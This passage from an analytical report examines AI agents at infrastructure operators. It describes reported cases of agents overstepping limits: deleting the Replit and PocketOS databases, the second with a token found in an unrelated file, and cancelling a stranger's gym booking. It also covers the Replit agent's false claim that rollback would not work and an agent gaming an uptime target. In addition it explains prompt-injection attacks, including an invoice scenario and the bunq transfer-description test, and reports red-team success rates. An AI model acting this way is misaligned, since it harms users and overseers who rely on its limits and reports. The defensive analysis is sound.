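The energy companies also differ on who is responsible when an autonomous system does something unintended. Their own technical team is mainly responsible according to 36%, while 26% mainly hold the vendor responsible. Companies that hold the vendor responsible have less reason to look closely at what their suppliers have switched on.

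Poor communication between departments could have a similar effect. In Cisco's survey, 43% of respondents reported limited or no cooperation between IT and OT teams, according to TechInformed. The IT department might properly approve an agent that reads production data without the engineers who run the plant ever hearing of it. Surveys can also miss such agents, since respondents can only report the systems they know about.

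The state inquiries share this weakness. A utility that compiles its inventory from purchasing records will miss an agent that an employee set up with a personal subscription. To find such an agent, the utility would have to search its network traffic and check which outside programs have access to staff accounts. Records of what AI systems have done may not help much. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, quoted an expert who believed that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's judgement, but if it is correct, many utilities would struggle to trace the actions of even the systems they have approved.

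### Evidence at each level of access

The clearest case is Duke Energy, at Level 2, although most of the detail comes from the supplier. Level 1 uses are probably more common. In the S&P Global survey, summarising text was the most common general use of AI, reported by 78% of companies, and the cooperative in the NEETRAC interviews uses a language model to search plant documents. But tools that only summarise text or answer questions are not necessarily agents, so their wide use does not show that agents are widely used.

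There is less evidence for level 3. Energy companies use AI in customer service and data management, and both jobs can involve changing records. But neither Consolidated Edison nor S&P Global describes software permitted to change them by itself.

The closest evidence of agents at level 4 is the 5.0% of respondents who have agents in production for OT security. An agent that flags a suspicious login for an analyst is at level 2, and is at level 4 only if it can block the account itself. Nozomi Networks reports that companies first introduce AI where it can sift large amounts of data and help experienced staff investigate. This suggests that most of these agents advise people, though some may also change settings.

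None of these accounts describes a language-model agent that commands physical equipment in live service (level 5). Operators may have reasons not to publicise such a system, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that none exists. Two of the survey results could easily be mistaken for proof that agents already do this. One is Cisco's 61%, because Cisco described the operations as ones where performance and security have "direct physical consequences". AI of some kind does run machinery at many of these companies, but the figure includes robots and vision systems that involve no language model.

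In a survey by S&P Global, about a quarter of the AI projects that energy companies had funded in the previous 12 months aimed for full autonomy, meaning that the AI would eventually act without human intervention. Another 25% aimed for autonomy under set conditions. Many projects may never reach these goals, since the companies had terminated a third of their recent projects. The actions could also be entirely clerical. For example, a fully autonomous agent might close duplicate repair requests without controlling any equipment.

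Some operators may not know which level their systems have reached. Only 11.9% of Takepoint's respondents had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or the continuity of operations. Without this mapping, a company could mistake a level 5 system for a level 2 one.

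## How an attacker can use an operator's own agent

An attacker who can influence an operator's AI agent can use the agent's permissions without having any of their own. One method is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. The attacker can also take over a tool or account the agent depends on. Either way, the resulting payment, message or firewall change comes from an account the operator trusts. Unless an operator has mapped what its agents can do, it doesn't know what an attacker could do through them.

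### A hypothetical attack on a purchasing agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe one such attack in an invented scenario. An organisation installs an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when the agent starts work. Over time, other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output.

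An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses. The agencies do not specify the tool, but it could be a service that looks up suppliers' addresses. The attacker uses it to gain the agent's permissions, then changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, because the agent's account is allowed to do both. The audit log records these actions as a trusted agent's normal work, which delays detection.

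The attacker does not need a password for the finance system. Suppose the agent looks up a supplier's address, and the address service returns it with extra text added by the attacker. That text leads the model to request approval of a payment, and the software runs the request because the agent's account is allowed to approve payments. Each check has worked as designed, and the payment system has no record that the request began with an address lookup.

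An attacker can sometimes manipulate an agent without breaking into a tool. An agent that handles invoices has to read text from outside the organisation, so anyone who can send an invoice can get text to the model. The agencies give the example of a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The agent then acts with its own permissions and under its own name, as it does when an attacker has broken into a tool.

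### Permissions that are too broad or grow over time

The scenario's first mistake, granting too much access, is an old one in computer security, but agents make it easier to commit. Nobody specifies an agent's steps in advance, so it is hard to predict which systems it will need. Whoever sets up the agent has a reason to grant extra permissions, because a missing one stops a job and draws complaints, while an unnecessary one has no visible effect until somebody misuses it.

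Some excess permissions come from configuration errors or inherited roles. If an administrator places an agent in the "finance staff" group, the agent gets every right the group has now or gains later. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also mention a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

Permissions can also accumulate, a problem known as scope creep. A purchasing agent might begin with access to price lists, then get access to contracts to check terms, and later to email to follow up on late deliveries. Each addition is reasonable by itself, but an account that can both read outside email and approve payments gives outsiders a possible route to the payments. Reviewers who check one new permission at a time could easily miss the combination.

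### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into doing what they could not do themselves. This works because most systems check which account is making a request, not who caused it. In the purchasing scenario, the finance system correctly identifies the agent but cannot identify the attacker.

An attacker who already has access to the agent does not need hidden text. In the agencies' software-update example, a malicious insider who lacks permission to delete firewall logs asks the agent to delete them. The agent has that permission because the organisation gave it broad write access to install patches.

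Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check the requester's own rights before it acts. But David C, a technical director at the UK's NCSC, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models are "inherently confusable" because they can take instructions from any text they process, and he did not think developers could remove that risk. He advised designers to assume that a successful injection could do as much harm as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. Even without knowing anything about the model, an operator that would not let a stranger use the purchasing agent's account has reason to worry about letting strangers' text reach the agent.

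### Stolen credentials and outdated checks

An agent proves its identity to other systems with a secret key or token. Because the agent may run overnight with nobody present, the operator has to store the key where the agent's software can use it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal such keys when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. Sharing a key saves work during setup, but the operator then cannot tell from the log which agent acted, and cancelling the key stops every agent that uses it.

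With a stolen key, the attacker can bypass the language model and send commands straight to the finance system under the agent's name. Training the model to refuse suspicious requests does not stop this attack. Monitoring software may not help much either, because it typically looks for departures from an account's normal behaviour, and an attacker who imitates the agent's usual work may cause none.

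Another weakness arises when software checks permissions only at start-up and reuses the result. Checking once is simple and fast, and it suits a program that does the same thing every day, but an agent's next action depends on what it has just read. Permission to open customer accounts may be appropriate at start-up but may become dangerous after the agent has processed a hostile message.

In the agencies' hypothetical customer-support case, the organisation gives an unvetted scheduling component broad access at start-up. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent still relies on that authorisation, so it can use account-management functions that should require a new check for each request. Poor separation between the organisation's agents then lets the attacker reach those that handle billing and refunds.

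### Trust between agents

Dividing work among agents saves little if one agent repeats all of another's work, so designers often let one agent accept another's output without checking it. If an attacker gains control of one agent, the others may act on whatever it sends.

An attacker can influence an agent that never receives outside text directly. Suppose a power company, as a precaution, uses one agent to read suppliers' emails and another to make payments. The email agent copies a false instruction from a hostile message into its summary. The payment agent receives that summary from an internal source, with nothing to show that part of it came from a stranger. Separating the two agents helps only if the software also limits what can pass between them, for example to an invoice number and an amount.

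If agents communicate over an insecure connection, an attacker can also alter their messages, replay old ones or send new ones under a trusted agent's name. The receiving agent may then carry out the attacker's instruction even if it is working correctly.

### Malicious tools under familiar names

Attackers can publish a malicious tool or agent under the same name as a legitimate one, or a similar name. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this "squatting". A developer may install the wrong tool by mistake, and an agent that chooses tools while it is running can do the same without anyone seeing the name.

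Agents choose tools partly by their written descriptions. The agencies warn that poor or misleading descriptions make this choice unreliable and that agents select persuasively described tools more often. A tool's publisher normally writes its description, so an attacker who publishes a tool can word the description to attract agents.

Reviewing a tool before installation does not remove the risk, because some tools and agents load new software packages as they run. A utility could approve a harmless version and later be running a different one. A compromised component can also reach every other organisation that uses it.

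### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

Security specialists often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A badly built website might insert whatever a visitor types in a search box directly into such a command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a search term can then make the database run it. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before adding the visitor's words, so the database treats those words only as a value to look up.

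The solution works because SQL has a strict grammar, which lets software separate a command from a value. Ordinary language has no equivalent, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. A language model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. A developer can label a supplier's email as data that the model should not take instructions from, but the label is just more text, so it makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the email without ruling it out.

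Filters have a similar limit. They can block phrases from earlier attacks, but David C notes that there are endless ways to reword them. An agent that ignored every instruction in outside text would be of little use in purchasing, because a supplier may have a good reason to ask for a corrected order or a delivery to a different depot.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and claims a mathematical proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models of the current type. The argument has three parts:

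- Once a model has converted trusted and untrusted text into the same internal form, it cannot reliably recover which was which.
- The untrusted text takes part in the same computation that determines the model's next action.
- Training uses a finite number of examples, so it cannot guarantee correct behaviour for the infinite number of ways to express the same instruction.

Even if the proof is sound, it applies only to models that don't enforce a separation between instructions and data, and developers might one day build models that do. It also rules out only perfect prevention, so a model that failed once in a billion attempts would be consistent with the proof and still safe enough for many purposes. David C makes a more cautious claim, writing that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. Operators also need to know how often attacks succeed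 in practice, which only testing can establish.

### How often attacks succeed in tests

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test of injection through outside data, a public competition. The security company Gray Swan ran it with AI developers and government AI institutes in the UK and the United States. Over three weeks, 464 people tried to misdirect agents built on 13 models. Across 41 scenarios, the agents used business tools, wrote software or operated a computer through its screen. In each scenario, the attacker controlled one piece of outside data, such as an email or web page.

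In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent performed the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one example, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. An injected instruction makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees an ordinary answer and misses the deadline. At an infrastructure operator, the same kind of attack could hide a supplier's safety notice.

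Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648, or roughly 3%, succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents using business tools, the closest match to a purchasing agent, were the most vulnerable, at 4.82%. The most resistant model failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

These percentages are not estimates of how often real attacks would succeed. Dziemian and colleagues describe them as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a criminal would usually have to guess. The percentages also count as attempts the trial runs that participants never submitted for judging. About 13% of the submitted attacks succeeded.

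An earlier competition compared attacks through outside data with attacks typed directly by the user. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Attacks through outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. These rates were evidently calculated from only some of the attempts, because the roughly 62,000 successes are only about 3% of 1.8 million. They are not comparable with the 2026 rates, but the gap between the two routes is large. It suggests that operators should worry at least as much about what their agents read as about who is allowed to talk to them.

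Newer models have resisted attacks better on some tests. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 on 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An operator's exposure can therefore vary tenfold depending on the model inside a product, and the product's supplier may choose or change that model.

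A model's rank can also depend heavily on the test. Anthropic reported another evaluation of attacks on its models without additional safeguards, and four of the models appear in both sets of results.

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts | Anthropic's other evaluation, with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.70% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% |
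| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.93% |

Sonnet 5 had the worst result of the four on the Gray Swan benchmark and the best in the other evaluation, so a buyer who saw only one of these results could choose the wrong model.

The attacker's goal also affects how often an attack succeeds. Many tests use an injected instruction unrelated to the user's request, such as printing a particular word. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also resist instructions that leave most of a correct answer in place but change one detail, such as the starting time in an event announcement. They evaluated seven models on ten sets of language tasks and two sets of agent tasks, allowing three attacks on each item. For every model, attacks that sought these small changes had a higher overall success rate than the standard ones.

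Even against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained specifically to resist injection, the attack success rate on the language tasks rose from 3.2% with the standard goals to 36.7% with plausible errors. For a purchasing agent, a plausible error might be a payment request that is accurate except for one changed account number. A low attack success rate in a test with obviously irrelevant goals is weak evidence that the agent would resist such a request.

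### What defences have achieved

Safeguards around the model can reduce the success rate. Anthropic tested a browser agent against an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work. With Opus 4.5 and no added safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. An older set of safeguards reduced this to 7.6%, and an improved set reduced it to 1.4%. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

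No attack succeeded in the 129 test scenarios, which is the best evidence that agents will not always be easy to misdirect. But the developer was testing its own software, and an operator that connects the model to a maintenance database has a different system from the one tested. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the result is also statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%.

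Attack success rates against the earlier Opus 4.6 varied widely by setting. VentureBeat reported that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

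Defences can also look stronger than they are if testers use only old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original tests of most had found success rates near zero. Some of the defences were meant to stop users from obtaining forbidden content, which is a different problem, but a supplier's low attack success rate is still weak evidence for a buyer unless the testers knew about the defence and tried to get around it.

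### How a small failure rate adds up

A low success rate may still be too high for an agent that reads a great deal of hostile text. Suppose each hostile item has a 1% chance of success and the agent reads 200 of them. The chance that one item fails is 0.99, so the chance that all 200 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87, or 87%

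Only hostile items count towards the risk. If an agent reads 200 supplier emails and two are hostile, the same calculation gives about a 2% chance that at least one attack succeeds. At a success rate of 0.2%, the single-attempt figure for Opus 5, 200 hostile items would give about a 33% chance. Better models reduce the risk, but a persistent attacker can offset part of the improvement by sending more hostile items.

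The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of another, but real attempts often aren't. In the extreme case, if an attacker sends the same text 200 times to a model that always responds to it in the same way, the chance of at least one success is still 1%. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts.

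A Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5 shows how large the difference was in one case. The measured figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the last column shows the result of applying the formula to the 4.7% rate for a single attempt.

| Number of attempts | Measured chance of at least one success | Chance if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
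| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Treating attempts as independent predicted the attacker's success rate fairly well for ten attempts but poorly for 100. One likely reason is that the average hides differences between scenarios. If a model nearly always resists in some scenarios and fails quickly in others, extra attempts add little once the attacker has succeeded in the easy ones. For an operator, the actual rate of 63% after 100 attempts is hardly more reassuring than the 99% that independence would predict, though the attacker has to make those attempts without anyone noticing. David C suggests watching for failed requests to tools, because attackers are likely to need several tries.

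Limiting an agent's permissions does not lower the 87% chance that at least one attack succeeds if the agent still reads the same material, but it limits the damage a successful attack can do. If a purchasing agent can approve payments of any size, a successful attack could lead to a fraudulent payment. If the agent can only prepare payments for staff to approve, the attack produces a false draft, and the money moves only if staff also fail to notice. If it can only sort invoices into folders, the worst outcome is that some are misfiled.

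David C relays a rule for limiting an agent's privileges, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A supplier cannot approve its own invoice, so an agent that has just read the supplier's email should not be able to approve the invoice either. The rule would prevent many convenient uses of agents, which is one reason operators may be reluctant to follow it.

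### Known cases at infrastructure operators

The closest public case at an operator is a security test at bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Its app includes an AI assistant that answers questions about a customer's account. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their security company, Blue41, found a way to misuse the assistant with a bank transfer of €0.02.

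The testers placed an instruction in the transfer's description, a field that the sender fills in. When the recipient asked the assistant to show recent transactions, the software fetched the description with the other records and gave it to the model. The assistant could then show the recipient a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app. The attacker did not need to access the recipient's phone or install malware.

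The attack relied on the customer believing the assistant's reply. The assistant did not have to move any money, so limits on its use of tools would not have been enough to stop the attack. Other operators also hold text that outsiders can write, such as fault reports from a water company's customers or referral letters to a hospital. Blue41 sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as widespread, but its description of the weakness matches the NCSC's.

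There appears to be no public report of a criminal or hostile state taking over an infrastructure operator's own agent in this way. In the incidents that CISA has described, intruders brought their own attack software. Researchers carried out most of the published attacks on agents. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Anthropic's browser agent Claude for Chrome and the stored memory that some agents consult in later jobs.

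*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to insert instructions into material that agents read. This shows that criminals are interested in the method, but not that anyone has used it successfully against a utility or hospital.

The lack of known cases may mean that few operators have agents worth attacking. Most uses that energy companies have described are at levels 1 and 2, where an attacker could corrupt an answer or a study but not approve a payment. Attacks may also have happened without anyone recognising them. A log that records only the operator's own agent would look much the same whether the agent had made a mistake or followed an attacker's instruction.

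## How agents cause harm without an attacker

An AI agent can do serious damage even without an attacker, by doing its job badly. In April 2026 an agent deleted the entire database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, causing a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Such accidents fall mainly under behaviour and structure, two of the five risks that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list.

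### Misread instructions

People give incomplete instructions and rely on the listener to fill in the rest. Suppose a supervisor at the hypothetical water company tells the repair agent to "clear the old work orders", meaning that crews should finish the overdue repairs. The agent instead closes every order more than 30 days old, including the one for the failing pump bearing. Its account has permission to close orders, so the software runs each request without an error. Because the list is now shorter, staff may take longer to notice that nobody did the repairs.

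A new clerk could misunderstand the same sentence, but would probably close orders slowly enough for a colleague to notice. An agent can close hundreds in a few minutes. The six agencies recommend that agents stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain, which helps only if the software detects the uncertainty. Here the model produced one reading of the sentence and did not indicate that another was possible.

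### Targets that leave something out

An agent can also understand its target correctly and meet it in a way that defeats the purpose. The agencies call this specification gaming. Their hypothetical example is an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime, the share of time it is running. The agent disables security updates because they often require a restart, which counts as downtime.

The agent increases uptime by about 0.02% by avoiding a ten-minute restart each month. A manager who looks only at the uptime figure sees an improvement, even though the system is accumulating known security flaws. The agencies elsewhere give "Minimise downtime for this server" as an ordinary example of an agent's goal, and that goal also leaves out security.

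The designer can add a rule that the agent must keep software up to date. The agent might then postpone each update to the last permitted day, or install it without the restart needed for it to take effect. Each rule closes one loophole, which someone must first anticipate. The agencies therefore advise developers to look for such shortcuts during testing and to list forbidden actions explicitly.

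### The gym-booking case

The case that prompted the Australian Signals Directorate's reminder of 11 August 2026 seems to combine both kinds of failure. According to Information Age, the magazine of Australia's professional body for computing, an Australian man who gave his name only as Andrew asked OpenClaw to book his morning gym classes. OpenClaw is a program that lets a language model operate websites and other services for its user.

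The agent got around the limit on advance bookings and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, then asked whether it could move him up. The agent sent the booking system a request to cancel the first person's reservation. The system did not check whether the request came from that person, so the cancellation went through and Andrew moved to third. When he asked the agent to reverse the change, it replied that it could not add the person back.

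The agent met Andrew's target by booking months ahead, which the gym had tried to prevent. The cancellation may also have been a misreading, because Andrew had asked whether something was possible and the agent tested this on a real customer.

The evidence comes largely from Andrew and his messages with the agent. He works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, and Information Age reports considerable public scepticism about his story. The gym software company would not discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic, whose Claude model ran the agent, declined to comment, according to Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class*. The Australian Signals Directorate cited an ABC News report and did not mention any investigation of its own, so its reminder is good evidence of the agency's concerns but does not independently confirm the incident.

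The reminder also warned organisations with online services that agents may find and exploit flaws quickly and on a large scale. Customers' agents can therefore cause accidents for infrastructure operators too. If a hospital's appointment system lacked the same check, a patient's assistant could cancel a stranger's scan while looking for an earlier date. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from leading developers "will usually reject such kinds of behaviour". Even if he is right, an operator can't choose which model its customers use. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) discussed the case alongside AI developers' own agents that had strayed into other networks.

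### False information that other agents accept

The six agencies attribute language models' plausible but false statements to training, which typically rewards answers that resemble material people rated highly and does not teach a model to recognise when a question goes beyond its knowledge. Giving the agent the right documents reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the model may still use what it learned in training, often without indicating this.

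When agents rely on each other's output, one false statement can spread. Suppose an agent at the water company summarises a pump's history, finds a gap in the records and fills it with "bearing replaced in March". A scheduling agent reads the summary and cancels the repair. A purchasing agent sees no repair scheduled and cancels the order for the part. An employee who compares the three records finds that they agree, because all three rely on the same invented entry.

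An incident at Amazon shows part of this process, with a person in place of the second agent. Responding to press reports about outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that one involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company said that none of the outages involved AI-written code and that AI did not cause even this one. It blamed its own systems for letting an engineering team's error have a broader impact than it should have.

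### Hand-offs that exhaust shared systems

The agencies' scenario for structural risk begins with a small fault in the software that coordinates several agents. One agent plans the work, another retrieves information and a third carries out the steps. Because of the fault, they keep revising the plan and handing each other unclear subtasks. Each hand-off produces more messages and tool calls, until their shared systems run short of capacity.

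If every agent fails to settle its subtask, splits it in two and passes both halves on, one job becomes 1,024 after ten rounds and more than a million after 20. At the water company, the agents might overload the maintenance database and delay control-room staff who need it, without any agent exceeding its permissions. Limits on the number of requests would contain the overload, provided that staff and essential programs do not share the agents' limit.

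Overload can also produce false information. When the database stops responding, an agent may make up the missing result and the next agent may accept it. The agencies' scenario later adds a malicious or misconfigured tool, but everything before that can happen by accident.

There is less public evidence for this mechanism than for the others. The agencies' example is invented, and none of the incidents described here involved it. Research on the subject is recent. In August 2026, the Australian AI Safety Institute released a study of agents that interact with one another, which Solomon announced in *When AI agents interact* (2026).

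### How small errors add up over a long task

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail often if its tasks have many steps. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that 20 steps all succeed is then:

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82, or 82%

Almost one task in five therefore contains at least one error. The table applies the same formula to other cases. Its reliability figures are assumptions chosen to show the pattern, not measurements of any agent.

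| Reliability of each step | 20 steps all succeed | 50 steps all succeed | 100 steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 8% | 1% |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

To complete 99% of its 20-step tasks without error, an agent could afford only about one mistake in every 2,000 steps.

The formula counts errors rather than harm, and many errors are harmless or easy to correct. If the repair agent looks up a pump number that does not exist, the database returns an error and the model can try again. Deliberate checks also give the agent a chance to correct its errors. If a check after each step catches nine errors in ten before they take effect, and the agent then gets the step right, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the share of 20-step tasks without a lasting error rises from 82% to 98%.

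The timing of checks on an agent's work matters as much as their accuracy. A review at the end of a task may reveal that an earlier step was wrong, but if that step deleted a file or sent an order to a supplier, the damage has already happened.

Checks also work poorly when the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose two agents each misjudge 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, both misjudge the same case only 0.01% of the time. If they run on the same model and make all the same errors, both are wrong in 1% of cases, and the second agent adds no protection. The agencies recommend having redundant agents check each other's output. An operator that does this with two copies of the same model may get much less protection than two agents with independent errors would provide.

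Correlated errors can increase the number of successful tasks. If all the mistakes fell in the same few tasks, as many as 99% of 20-step tasks could finish without error instead of 82%, but the remaining 1% would go wrong at every step.

### Several operators with one supplier

The same reasoning applies when several operators depend on the same model. For example, ten neighbouring water companies might each have an agent with a 1% chance of making a serious mistake on any given day.

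| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one company fails | About 10% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail together | Practically zero | 1% |

Faults shared by many operators cause failures on fewer days than separate faults would, but the failures are much worse because they happen at the same time. Operators of essential services often help one another. A water company can borrow a neighbour's repair crew, and a hospital can send patients elsewhere, but only if the other operator is not dealing with the same failure. A flawed update to a widely used model could cause simultaneous failures. So could an outage at a cloud provider, which would stop all the agents running there even if every model worked correctly.

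Real operators would fall between the two columns. They give their agents different instructions, tools and permissions, so one fault in a model need not have the same effect everywhere. Outsiders cannot easily judge how many operators depend on the same few suppliers. In one known case, Duke Energy depends on AWS, a large cloud provider, to manage its planning agents.

### The Replit database deletion

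In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software from plain-language descriptions, deleted Jason Lemkin's live database. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, and had spent nine days building an application for it. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything, an instruction he called a code freeze and repeated eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze was only text in the conversation, and the agent still had direct access to the database. Replit then used a single database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. After some queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that erased the live records.

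Many reports repeated the agent's later explanation that it had "panicked". A language model generates such explanations the same way it generates any other text, so they are weak evidence of what went wrong. The shared database and the unrestricted access are better established, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent in development had deleted production data, which he called "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025).

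The agent also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. He tried it anyway and recovered the data. SaaStr said the agent was trying to conceal what it had done. According to TechTarget, Masad gave the simpler explanation that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". If so, the model filled a gap in its knowledge with a plausible answer. Either way, Lemkin could have lost the data if he had believed it.

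The Stack, a technology news site, called "production" a grand term for a quickly made pet project. It noted that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and that Replit's introductory documentation explained how to roll back a database. These are good reasons not to treat the case as a corporate disaster, but they don't change the main finding that an agent with write access carried on despite repeated instructions to stop.

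Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving the restore function and giving the agent access to its documentation. It also began work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

### The PocketOS database deletion

The PocketOS accident nine months later had a worse outcome. The company was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for tests, when a login did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. To do this, it used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to its task, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

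With a single request, an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database and all the backups that Railway kept with the volume. The token it used gave it permissions beyond those intended. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and caused significant data loss. Most of the detail comes from the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, who had reason to stress his suppliers' failures.

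Lemkin, Crane and Andrew used three different products, but the agents in all three ran on Anthropic's Claude models. An operator can therefore buy from several vendors and still depend on one model developer. These cases do not show that Claude models are more prone to accidents, because there is no count of how many agents of each kind were in use.

### The AWS outage and Amazon's reply

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour outage at AWS in December 2025. The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Engineers had asked Kiro to make changes, and the agent reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. The outage mainly affected China.

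Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It called the interruption brief without saying how long it lasted. Quinn (2026) pointed out in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that this was the first of two public corrections of the newspaper in three weeks. The second concerned the shopping site and the outdated wiki.

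Both sides accept that AI tools were involved and describe excessive access. Amazon told the newspaper it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but it had the permissions of the engineer using it, which were broader than expected. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the tools had no mandatory peer review at the time. Perhaps approval was the usual practice, but the engineer's permissions allowed Kiro to skip it.

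The Stack reprinted a senior Amazon employee's comment to the Financial Times that there had been two outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false". Public evidence does not settle whether the second outage happened, so only the December outage is a reasonably well-established case.

### What the incidents imply for essential services

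| Incident | Access the agent used | Level | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym booking | A system that let users cancel one another's reservations | 3 | One customer lost a place | The agent could not reverse it |
| Replit | Direct access to live data | 3 | About 2,400 records deleted | The user restored them |
| PocketOS | A token from an unrelated file | 4 | Database and backups deleted | Outage of 30 hours |
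| AWS | An engineer's overly broad permissions | 4 | One service interrupted in one region | Reportedly 13 hours |

Only the AWS outage happened at a company that provides an essential service. Information technology is one of the 16 US critical infrastructure sectors, and many other operators run their software on AWS. But the outage affected Cost Explorer, a reporting tool, and Amazon says computing, storage and databases were unaffected. A similar mistake in one of those services could have disrupted many customers at once.

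The causes of the other three cases could also arise at a water company, which might leave a powerful token in an old file or keep its backups where one command deletes them together with the originals. If an agent deleted the company's data, the pumps would normally keep running on their controllers, but crews would lose the repair history and open work orders. Recovery would depend partly on whether a backup survived. In the Replit case, Lemkin still had an earlier version to return to, but the PocketOS agent deleted the backups in the same request as the data.

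The cases provide almost no evidence of how often such accidents happen. They became public because users posted about them or employees spoke to reporters. A utility has stronger reasons to keep an accident quiet, and outsiders may never hear of one that staff repair within an hour.

### Are these ordinary access-control failures?

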